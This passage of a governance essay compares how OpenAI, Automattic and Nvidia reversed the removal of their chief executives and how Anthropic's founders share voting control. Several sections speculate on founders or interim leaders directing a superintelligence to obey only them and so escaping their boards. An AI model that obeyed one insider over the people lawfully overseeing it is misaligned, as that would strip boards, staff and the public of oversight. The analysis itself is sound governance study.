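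None of this gives Altman the kind of control Musk has at SpaceX, because OpenAI's board can dismiss him. At xAI, the co-founders' exits probably changed formal control very little, because Musk was already in charge. But both companies lost people with the standing to argue with the person at the top and the knowledge to notice what was happening. If xAI built a superintelligence, some of its engineers would have the access to change the system's instructions. It could matter a lot whether those engineers had founded the company with Musk or been hired by him to replace the people who had.

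Musk's claim that the ability to leave is a founder's greatest power was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. OpenAI then had 55 employees, and Musk refused to keep funding it unless Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying. By July 2026 it had about 4,500 employees and had continued to operate without Musk, the group that founded Anthropic, Sutskever, Schulman and Murati. xAI also seems to have carried on without several of its co-founders, who had already left when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion.

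So far, Brockman and Sutskever's prediction looks right for people who leave one at a time. A large group leaving together can still do serious damage, at least until AI can do their work.

### New rivals

Departing founders can also start rival companies. Disputes at OpenAI helped to produce xAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. New rivals make it harder for any one company to control advanced AI, and they let founders who lost an argument at one company pursue their own approach at another.

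But a new rival doesn't have to share power any more widely than the old company did. Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk control of OpenAI, partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Their refusal kept OpenAI from coming under one person's control, but Musk then founded his own AI company, which he now controls through SpaceX.

The rivalry can also be bitter. Besides the trade-secret case, Musk's companies sued OpenAI and Apple in 2025, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Texas is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, 凤凰网 reported. Former co-founders who are suing each other may struggle to agree on limits to what they build, even when both would prefer them.

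Building a rival also takes time. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, more than two years after its founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI was still far from superintelligence. A founder who left after superintelligence existed would have to catch up with a competitor that could use it to stay ahead and to buy or hire whatever the founder needed.

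## Why some removals are reversed

Steve Jobs waited twelve years to regain control of Apple, but three other founders returned much faster. Sam Altman was back at OpenAI in less than five days in November 2023. Matt Mullenweg regained control of the web-publishing company Automattic after 33 hours in September 2026, and Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia after eleven days in November 2026.

Of the three, only Mullenweg seems to have had enough votes to replace the directors who had moved against him. Altman had no shareholder votes, and Huang had less than 4%. Both returned because other people pressured their boards.

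### OpenAI in November 2023

A six-person nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Three of the directors were co-founders who worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of Quora. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. On paper, they had more power than Apple's directors had in 1985.

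When Altman became chief executive, he privately told his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three have confirmed this, though Altman denies that the promise was a condition of getting the title, and Brockman says it was informal. The promise was no use to Sutskever in 2023, because by then he distrusted Brockman as well.

#### The case against Altman

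That autumn, Sutskever collected about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents and sent them to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo with his own explanations. He used disappearing messages, and some of the images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid leaving a trace on company devices.

The memos accused Altman of misleading executives and directors, including about safety procedures. In one example, Altman had apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that a new model didn't need safety approval, and cited OpenAI's general counsel. When Murati asked the general counsel, he said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has since said the matter was "not a big deal".

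No single document proved serious wrongdoing, and the argument for removal depended on the number of small incidents. A series of small incidents may be a good reason to stop trusting a chief executive, but it is very hard to explain in a press release.

#### The five days

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever invited Altman to a video call and read him a short statement firing him. The board told the public that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" and, on legal advice, said little more. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the firing moments before the announcement. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out whether Altman had committed embezzlement or sexual harassment and found no sign of either.

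The directors kept their plan to remove Altman secret well enough to win the vote, but this meant they had not prepared any investors, managers or staff to support them afterwards. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, with lawyers, a public relations adviser and several of his executives.

The first serious pressure to reinstate Altman came from an investor, Thrive Capital, which had been about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. This gave employees a large financial reason to want his return, including those who might have had no opinion about his candour.

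Microsoft then said it would set up a new AI group for Altman and anyone who left OpenAI with him. The first people to quit in a mass resignation may usually find that nobody follows them, but this offer solved that problem by letting employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They probably felt less strongly than that number suggests, because colleagues called and messaged people who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. Murati still signed, though she had given Sutskever material for his memos and had been the board's first choice as interim chief executive. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

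In principle, the directors could have accepted the staff's departure, because they were supposed to put OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of the company's survival. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would go on building the same technology under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them. The directors could have kept their seats but would have had no control over that work.

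#### The new board and the inquiry

Altman demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

During the negotiations, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to propose a board of D'Angelo, the former Facebook executive Bret Taylor and the former Harvard president Lawrence Summers. He suggested that Taylor handle the investigation into what had happened. OpenAI ended up with that board. McCauley later testified that when Taylor was previously a candidate for a seat, she worried that he would defer to Altman.

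The departing directors had made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay, and he rejoined the board. The company published no report, only about 800 words that mentioned a "breakdown in trust". According to people involved, the lawyers never wrote a report and gave their findings to Taylor and Summers orally.

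Six people close to the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit what came out. It appears to have focused heavily on finding clear crimes, though the directors had accused Altman of dishonesty. Some of the lawyers defended it as careful and independent, and Taylor called it thorough. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell who is right. After Altman won, he helped choose the people who decided whether he was honest enough to run OpenAI, which the board had been trying to establish.

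### Automattic in September 2026

Automattic owns WordPress.com, the social network Tumblr and the online store software WooCommerce. Mullenweg founded it in 2005, two years after he and Mike Little created WordPress, the free software that runs more than 40% of websites. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) is the fullest account of his removal.

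On Wednesday, September 9, the board voted to put Mullenweg on paid leave. *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* (Cole, 2026) reports the message in which he announced this to the whole company. He wrote that Mark Davies, the chief financial officer, had conspired behind his back with the directors Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. Davies became interim chief executive, and Mullenweg kept his seat on the board.

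According to Techstrong.it, he also said that he received the resolution only 50 minutes before the meeting and that the board refused him time to have his own lawyer read it. The directors may have been trying to avoid a leak like the one that revealed Jobs's plan at Apple.

Late on Thursday, Mullenweg told staff that he was "in control" again and that the board was back in agreement, according to Slashdot's *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'* (2026). By the company's count, he had been out for 33 hours and 20 minutes. Schneider and Decker resigned from the board, and Mullenweg removed Dunwoody, according to Dina's *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (2026). Davies and the chief legal officer were also gone.

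On Saturday a spokesperson said that Mullenweg was chairman and chief executive "with full support of the board" (Dina, 2026, *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*). It's not clear how many directors the board had by then. Roytburg describes a board of six, but on the day of the vote Automattic's website listed only four: Mullenweg and the three who had opposed him. If the website was right and those three had left before the statement, Mullenweg was the only remaining director.

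#### How many votes he had

Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of Automattic's votes. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the figure, but an arrangement he described in 2021 could explain it. He wrote that investors in every funding round since 2011 had given him a proxy to vote their shares. Under that arrangement, a founder can sell a large part of a company without losing any votes to the buyers.

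Buybacks could also have given Mullenweg more votes. In 2021 Automattic spent $250 million buying back about 3% of its stock, mainly from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $7.5 billion. A Delaware company can't vote its own stock, but Mullenweg wrote that Automattic could later resell the shares to new investors. If those investors signed the usual proxy letting him vote their shares, he would have gained votes that had belonged to employees.

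Someone with 84% of the votes can normally replace an entire board by signing a written consent, as Omar did in the invented company. Dunwoody's removal suggests that Mullenweg did something similar, since one director can't normally expel another.

This is still an inference, because Mullenweg has declined to say how he regained control. Techstrong.it noted that Automattic had not said whether the proxies were still in force. Under Delaware law, a proxy lapses after three years unless it sets a longer term, and the person who gave it can often revoke it.

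A person familiar with the fund manager BlackRock's stake told Roytburg that they had learned of the board's vote from the news and could not understand how Mullenweg had reversed it. BlackRock bought its shares in the 2021 round, when, according to Mullenweg, the investors gave him their votes.

#### What nobody has explained

The directors have never said publicly why they acted. Several of them had been Mullenweg's mentors for years, so a simple grudge seems unlikely.

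The most obvious possible reason for the board's vote is Automattic's legal fight with WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites. WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg in October 2024, accusing them of attempted extortion. In July 2026 it asked the court to punish them for failing to preserve messages, which Automattic denied doing. That request was pending when the board voted, which suggests a link, but no director has said there was one.

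It is also unclear why the directors tried this against someone who could apparently replace them. They might have believed the proxies had lapsed, or expected him to go quietly, as many founders with voting control have done when their boards lost confidence in them. They may even have expected to lose and wanted their objection on record before the lawsuit got worse. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

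Automattic's employees had little influence on the outcome. Roytburg reports that 159 people had already left over Mullenweg's campaign against WP Engine, and they were presumably among the staff most likely to oppose him. A week after his return, employees said their questions were going unanswered and an anonymous internal forum had closed, according to *One Week After Board Crisis* (2026).

Later that month Mullenweg named four new directors: the novelist Hugh Howey, the relationship writer Amy Chan, and two co-founders of IRL, a social app that shut down after investigations found that nearly all its users were bots. He told the press that the next six months would determine Automattic's next 20 years. The old board included a retired general and a former Automattic chief executive, yet it held out against him for less than two days. The new board seems unlikely to oppose him.

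### Nvidia in November 2026

Huang had none of Mullenweg's protection, because his shares carried only about 3.6% of Nvidia's votes.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed to reinstate him within five days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but enforcing its decision risked losing most of the staff. If a superintelligent AI could do the employees' work, a threat to resign might no longer constrain whoever controlled the company.

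Five days later, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, opened a quarterly earnings call by saying that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On November 23 all ten directors voted to reinstate him, and he became president, chief executive and a director again that day.

#### The market

*Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value over the preceding weeks. Other AI stocks were falling too, so Huang's departure doesn't account for all of that loss.

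The rebound is probably a better measure of what investors thought Huang was worth. Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the day he returned (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Part of that rise reflected relief that the government had no objection to him. But few chief executives can have added a third to a company's value by returning, and directors who owe duties to shareholders could hardly ignore it.

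Some investors had worried that Nvidia's support for other AI companies would weaken without Huang. Technology founders, including Elon Musk, publicly lobbied for him. Paul Graham, founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake.

No one has reported that Nvidia's staff were part of this pressure. Bomey, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the directors did not consult senior managers about the reinstatement and told them only at the last minute.

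#### The US government

Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that Huang posed no risk to national security. President Donald Trump said that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" and had convinced it to take Huang back.

The government had two kinds of influence that an investor lacks. It decides which chips Nvidia may export to China, so its goodwill matters a great deal to the company. It also knows things that the directors can't find out. The best reason to keep Huang out was that a foreign spy might have compromised him. American intelligence agencies could judge this much better than a committee of directors and its lawyers, so once the administration said it had no concerns, the board lost that reason for refusing.

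Nobody has published what officials told the directors, so we can't tell whether the officials gave a real security assessment or just passed on the President's wishes. The FBI, the SEC and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, were still investigating when Huang returned. Bonta said that the President's intervention did "not bode well" for impartial federal enforcement of the law.

The President's influence is also hard to separate from the market's. The board faced both pressures in the same week, and either might have been enough to reverse the removal.

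#### The critics

Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Bomey that the board had shown a "total lack of backbone". He pointed out that Huang had hidden the affair from the directors and asked how they could rely on what he told them in future. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, accepted that Huang might be indispensable but didn't think this should make him unaccountable. He asked what limits the board could put on Huang if Huang could survive this.

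Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said the whole board should resign. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist, called the episode a sign of crony capitalism, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*.

The directors' long tenures don't explain the reversal very well. Huamani and Chan also quoted Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor who thinks directors stop being independent after about eight years. Five of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer than that, and three of those five, including Jones, had joined in 1993. But the same long-serving directors had accepted Huang's resignation, and the newer ones voted with them both times.

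The board's defenders can say that it did its job. Shareholders were losing money and wanted Huang back. Independent directors are continuing their investigation, and Huang has promised to cooperate. Nvidia has also created a committee on national security and export controls and started looking for a chief compliance officer. The business judgment rule would probably protect the board's decision in court.

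Jaworski's question is harder to answer. A board's power over a chief executive depends on the belief that the board might use it. Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation, then took him back after seeing how much his absence harmed the company, and he now knows the extent of that harm as well as they do. As of late November, all ten directors were still in place, with Jones as chairman and Kress as chief financial officer.

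### Votes, staff, investors and the state

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Automattic, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of office | Under 5 days | 33 hours | 11 days |
| Who had the formal power | The board alone | Probably Mullenweg, through proxies | The board, which shareholders elect |
| The leader's own votes | One of six on the board | 84% of shareholder votes, by his account | About 3.6% of shareholder votes |
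| Main leverage for a return | Staff and investors | Votes, as far as anyone can tell | Investors and the US government |
| Gone soon afterwards | Three of the four directors who dismissed him | All three directors who opposed him, the finance chief and the legal chief | Nobody |

Someone with enough votes can replace the directors who made a decision. Staff, investors and governments can usually only pressure the directors into reversing it, so their leverage depends on what the directors are afraid of losing.

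These pressures also reinforce each other. At OpenAI, Thrive gave the employees a reason to threaten to leave and Microsoft gave them somewhere to go, which made the letter much less risky to sign. At Nvidia, the government's approval made it easier for the directors to do what the market wanted.

In all three cases the pressure favoured the ousted leader, partly because only reversals were chosen. Investors at Uber used similar pressure to force Travis Kalanick out, and he never returned as chief executive. But an established leader does have an advantage, because employees, investors and officials already know and depend on that person, while an interim chief executive has had only a few days to win anyone over.

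#### If AI systems did the staff's work

OpenAI's board gave in because a company without researchers and engineers was worth very little. If AI systems did their work, the company would keep running without interruption even if 700 people walked out, so staff would be the first to lose their leverage.

Whether the staff's loss of leverage would make leaders harder to remove depends on who controls the AI. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring Altman back. If OpenAI's AI systems had done the staff's work and obeyed whoever the board appointed, the directors could have dismissed Altman, ignored the staff's letter and kept him out. If the systems had obeyed Altman personally, the board's vote would have had no effect, and he wouldn't have needed the letter.

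Investors would probably keep some influence for longer. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a company that has to raise billions of dollars to pay for it can't ignore its investors. An investor that also supplies the computers, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023, has even more influence, because a superintelligence needs computers to run on. This influence would fade if the company could use the system to earn its own money and build its own data centres.

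Investors valued Huang so highly because they believed nobody else could run Nvidia as well. If an AI system could do a chief executive's job, investors might not care much who held the title, and a board could dismiss a founder without losing a third of the company's value. But if the system took instructions only from the founder, the founder would be harder to replace than Huang has ever been.

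Votes would still decide who lawfully held office, since nothing in company law depends on having human employees. But Mullenweg's votes were useful because people acted on them. Once he was chief executive again, staff took his orders and Davies lost the job. If Davies had spent those 33 hours in charge of a superintelligence and told it to obey only him, Mullenweg could have replaced every director and still not regained control of the company.

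The gaps were longer at OpenAI and Nvidia. Murati supported Altman's return after briefly holding his job, and Kress returned to the job of finance chief without public protest. A removal can be reversed only if the interim leader is willing to hand the job back or can't stop others from taking it back. An interim leader who controlled a superintelligence might need only a few days to make the change permanent.

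The state's leverage depends least on what happens inside the company. A government can seize computers, cut off their electricity, block exports and arrest people, whether or not the company needs workers or investors. This leverage may therefore outlast the other three kinds, at least until a company's system is powerful enough to resist a government.

That is only partly reassuring, because the decisive officials at Nvidia may have been a President and his advisers, who spoke to the directors in private and did not have to explain themselves. People who rely on outside enforcement usually have courts in mind, which apply known rules and give reasons. A government that can put a founder back in charge of a company over its board's objections could do the same at a company with a superintelligence, and could ask for something in return.

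## How a group of founders can hold control together

Founders can also agree in advance to share control and write the agreement into the company's charter. Seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had such an arrangement when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Together they cast a majority of the shareholder votes, but none of them can cast those votes alone. A separate body chooses most of the directors.

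### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold about 1.1 billion new shares to the public at $83 each, and another 313 million to business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
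|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the entity through which the seven co-founders vote (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
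| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share carries however many votes it takes to reach 50.1%. If the Class A shares have A votes between them and the Class F share has f, then

f = 0.501(f + A)

which makes f about 1.004A. The shares that Anthropic sold in November came to roughly 8% of the company, so they diluted everyone's economic stake. But the Class F share's votes grew along with the Class A votes and stayed at 50.1%.

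Each of the seven founders owned about 2% of Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026). The October filing suggests about 1.4% each, or about 10% for the seven together. Lichtenberg reported that each founder had about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares.

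The Class F share lets these founders keep their votes after giving away 80% of their Anthropic equity, as they have pledged to do. Ordinary super-voting shares would not have suited them. With ten votes per share, a combined stake of 10% would have given them about 52% of the votes before the donations and about 17% after.

They can vote their Class A shares as well, which adds about five percentage points to the 50.1% if all seven agree.

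### Four votes out of seven

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown, the chief compute officer; and Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four would own less than 6% of the company.

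Pooling the votes lets four of the seven founders win a decision they could otherwise lose. If the founders had split the 50.1% equally and voted separately, each would have had about 7.2% of the votes, and four of them would have had 28.6%. The other three could have joined with the Class A holders and outvoted them with 71.4%. Under the pooled arrangement, the four win because the other three founders' combined 21.5% is cast with theirs, even though those three opposed the decision.

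So majority rule inside a controlling group protects the group from outsiders at the expense of its minority. In theory, a smaller group could use the same rule within the larger one. If four of the seven founders privately agreed to vote as most of the four wanted, three people could control the four, and through them the seven and the shareholder vote. Nobody has reported such an agreement at Anthropic.

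#### If they can't agree

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Class F share generally copies the Class A vote when no majority of the founders agrees. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes are also cast for it, so it gets 60% overall. The other shareholders then have real power, at least until the founders settle their disagreement.

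Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six can. If one founder left and nobody took the empty place, a group of three that would have lost 4–3 could instead force a 3–3 deadlock, which would hand the decision to the Class A holders. Three founders who expected most investors to support them might welcome a deadlock.

Dario Amodei would have some extra influence in that case. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him irrevocable proxies to vote those shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Inside Founder LLC, though, he has one vote in seven, like each of the other members.

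### What happens when a member leaves

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, lists the ways a founder can lose membership: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause".

The minimum shareholding is so low that, according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say. The founder would have about 4.8 million shares left, or only about 0.03% of the company, worth around $400 million at the listing price. The 80% pledge would leave each founder with ten times as many shares.

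The founders can also name successors. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders' lists are ranked and confidential. If every departing founder had a successor who was willing and eligible to serve, the group could stay at seven for decades. But Anthropic's other shareholders would not know in advance who would join.

Without successors, the number of people needed to control the vote would fall like this:

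| Members left | Majority | Extra votes the Amodeis would need if both stayed and voted together |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | Class F expires after 90 days | – |

At least two people are therefore needed to hold control for long. Two who had each kept only the minimum shareholding would together own about 0.06% of Anthropic and direct 50.1% of its votes. If only one member remained, that person might be able to direct the 50.1% alone for the 90 days before it expired, unless another rule prevents this.

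The last column is only arithmetic. There is no evidence that the Amodeis vote as a pair, and they might well disagree. But in a group this small, any two members who reliably vote together gain a lot of power each time someone else leaves, whether or not they caused the departure.

#### Removal for cause

Of the four grounds, "cause" is the most open to abuse, and the risk depends largely on who decides whether cause exists. If a majority of the members could decide, the same four people could expel the other three one at a time, and then three of the four could expel the fourth. The remaining three would have a reason to stop there, because expelling one more would leave two members and start the 90-day countdown.

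If the board decided whether to remove a member from Founder LLC, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have some influence over who belonged to it. If members lost their place when they were fired for misconduct, the chief executive might have that influence, since the other members work in a company he runs. A narrow definition of misconduct, which a founder could ask a court to apply, would make it much harder to control membership in any of these ways. Saverin had no such definition to rely on when Zuckerberg diluted his stake.

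### What the founders can't decide alone

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them with its single Class T share. Founder LLC and the Class A holders elect the other three, and Founder LLC decides who gets them whenever a majority of its members agrees. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats, and Anthropic had not named the third director when it filed.

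Popular AI warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' as if both were percentages of the same vote. The two powers apply to different decisions. The founders can't remove the trust's four directors by voting their Class F share, and those four could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three directors voted against it.

At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace any directors who dismissed him, and Mullenweg seems to have done that at Automattic. Amodei and his co-founders could not replace directors who dismissed him. To keep his job in a contested vote, Amodei would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors, assuming his own side voted together and every seat was full.

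The founders can still block the trust's directors on mergers and charter amendments. Under Delaware law, both normally need approval from the company's board and its shareholders. Four founders can vote down either kind of change, so the two groups have to cooperate on them.

#### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post about the company before its listing.

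They have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes mostly from choosing directors, who depend on executives for much of what they know about the company. OpenAI's board had the same problem in 2023 and relied on Sutskever's memos.

In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. According to loops, the rules at the time let the chief executive break any tie on the board. If that rule survived the listing, such a vacancy could produce a 3–3 vote that Dario Amodei would decide, perhaps even when the trust's directors opposed him. The trust can prevent this by filling its seats promptly.

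The founders gained the third board seat at the listing. It had belonged to a director elected by preferred shareholders, who are mostly earlier investors.

#### When the founders and employees can overrule the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The charter in force in early October gave other shareholders no way to do this. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. So loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not yet public.

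Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters, so the two groups can presumably overrule the trust only in particular situations.

The employees are supposed to be a check on the founders here, since the founders need their support. How well this works depends partly on how large a majority the founders need, and partly on whether employees are willing to oppose the people who run the company. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed Altman against the board in 2023.

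Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares. This stops rivals from collecting votes on how Anthropic governs itself. But people who are unhappy with a company's leaders are more likely to leave for a rival, so the remaining voters would gradually become friendlier to the founders. The group of voters could also become very small if AI systems replaced most of Anthropic's employees. The founders of a company with a superintelligence might have to persuade only a few dozen people whom they had chosen to keep.

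### Ben Mann

Ben Mann left OpenAI with the others and has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021. People often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC. According to a footnote in the October filing, he "will not participate in determining how our Class F common stock is voted".

The San Francisco Standard noticed the omission. Dina reported that a spokesperson told the newspaper that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Anthropic had called him a cofounder as recently as October 14. He co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental division.

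Mann does not count as an ousted founder. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had seven co-founders, and a company video about its co-founders that December featured seven people. Anthropic was sometimes leaving Mann out of the count long before the Class F share existed, and there is no sign that anyone took away a vote he had been promised. An eighth member would have raised the majority from four to five and made 4–4 ties possible, but nobody has given this as a reason for excluding him.

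### Palantir's three founders

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared Anthropic's plan to that of Palantir, a data analysis company that went public in 2020. Palantir's founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel put their Class F shares into a voting trust. As in Anthropic's plan, their control depends on keeping a minimum stake.

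Palantir's prospectus sets its founders' share of the votes at 49.999999%. This hardly limits them in practice, because for a majority they would need only about one in 50 million of the remaining votes, and many small shareholders don't vote at all.

The size of the group is a more important difference. In a group of three that decides by majority, two people can make a decision, but if one member leaves, the other two must agree on everything or find a way to break ties. Anthropic's group can lose four members before it is that small, and then its special share expires. If Palantir's group had a minimum of three members, its founders would lose control when the first one left.

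Palantir also has no equivalent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its founders vote on every board seat, while Anthropic's founders decide only three of seven. "Palantir-style" fairly describes how Anthropic's founders vote, but it leaves out this limit, which is the main one on what their votes can decide.

### The case for founder control

Anthropic argues that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people its work affects. Shareholders who wanted higher profits could still put pressure on the board. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders'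 votes were meant to help resist that pressure.

Anthropic has given up some revenue before, by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators. These decisions are some evidence that the founders mean what they say. They are weaker evidence that the founders needed a Class F share, because Anthropic made them without one. But it was then a private company whose investors had chosen to back its mission. Public shareholders may be less patient, especially after paying $83 a share.

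Anthropic also says it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture. Its seven co-founders have stayed together for more than five years, which is unusual among AI companies. But the company was growing quickly for most of that time, and they had less to fight over than they would if they controlled a superintelligence.

The founders' control is also meant to end eventually. Once the Class F share expires, the trust will keep electing most of the directors and the Class A holders will elect the rest. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story. This would slow down anyone buying up shares to take over the company, as well as shareholders with a good reason to change the board.

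### The case against it

Wise calls even seven people a worryingly small group. Public investors have to trust that the founders are fit to hold control, because their votes can't change who controls the Class F share. Anthropic itself warns in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, listed "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control" among the things that people had overlooked or mispriced.

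Investors could at least factor the terms into the price they paid. People who own no shares have to rely on the trust, and they don't elect its members either.

Ya Libnan points to companies that suffered because their leaders ignored investors. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. Outside shareholders sometimes notice a danger that a company's founders would prefer not to think about, so they don't always want the company to take more risks.

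Giving away their shares could also weaken the founders' incentive to avoid costly mistakes. After donating 80%, each would own about 0.28% of Anthropic, so a mistake that cost the company $10 billion would cost each of them $28 million. A loss of the same size at Meta would cost Zuckerberg $1.34 billion. Founders with little to gain from profits do seem better suited to making decisions where safety and profit conflict, but donating shares does not protect against a founder who wants power.

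Mowshowitz worries instead about what happens after the founders leave. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its members have impressive careers in health, economics, security and physics, but none is mainly known for work on controlling advanced AI. They might be good at noticing a dishonest executive but much worse at judging whether a model is safe to release.

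Anthropic is also using a Nasdaq exemption to put an insider, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates its directors, KSL reports. Nasdaq requires independent directors to run that committee unless the company is a "controlled company."

#### Seven insiders and one system

None of these votes covers what Claude is told to do, which Anthropic's executives and staff decide. If Anthropic built a superintelligence, four founders who wanted it to obey them would get little direct help from the Class F share and far more from their jobs. Brown, for example, is in charge of the company's computing power.

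The other founders' jobs would matter for the same reason. At SpaceX, nobody who works under Musk has a vote that he can't override. At Anthropic, up to three founders could lose a vote in Founder LLC and still be senior insiders who knew enough to notice if someone was changing whose orders the system followed. They could warn the trust's directors, who have the authority to dismiss the chief executive. That would work only if they found out in time and the people with access to the system still obeyed the board.

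## How often founding teams narrow, and who ends up in control

To learn how often founders lose control, researchers have to study ordinary start-ups, including those that never became famous, because the disputes at Apple, Facebook and OpenAI can't show this. Noam Wasserman, a business school professor, has probably done the most of this work. According to the writer Voyles, he spent a decade gathering data on more than 10,000 start-ups, partly to learn "which cases are representative and which are outliers".

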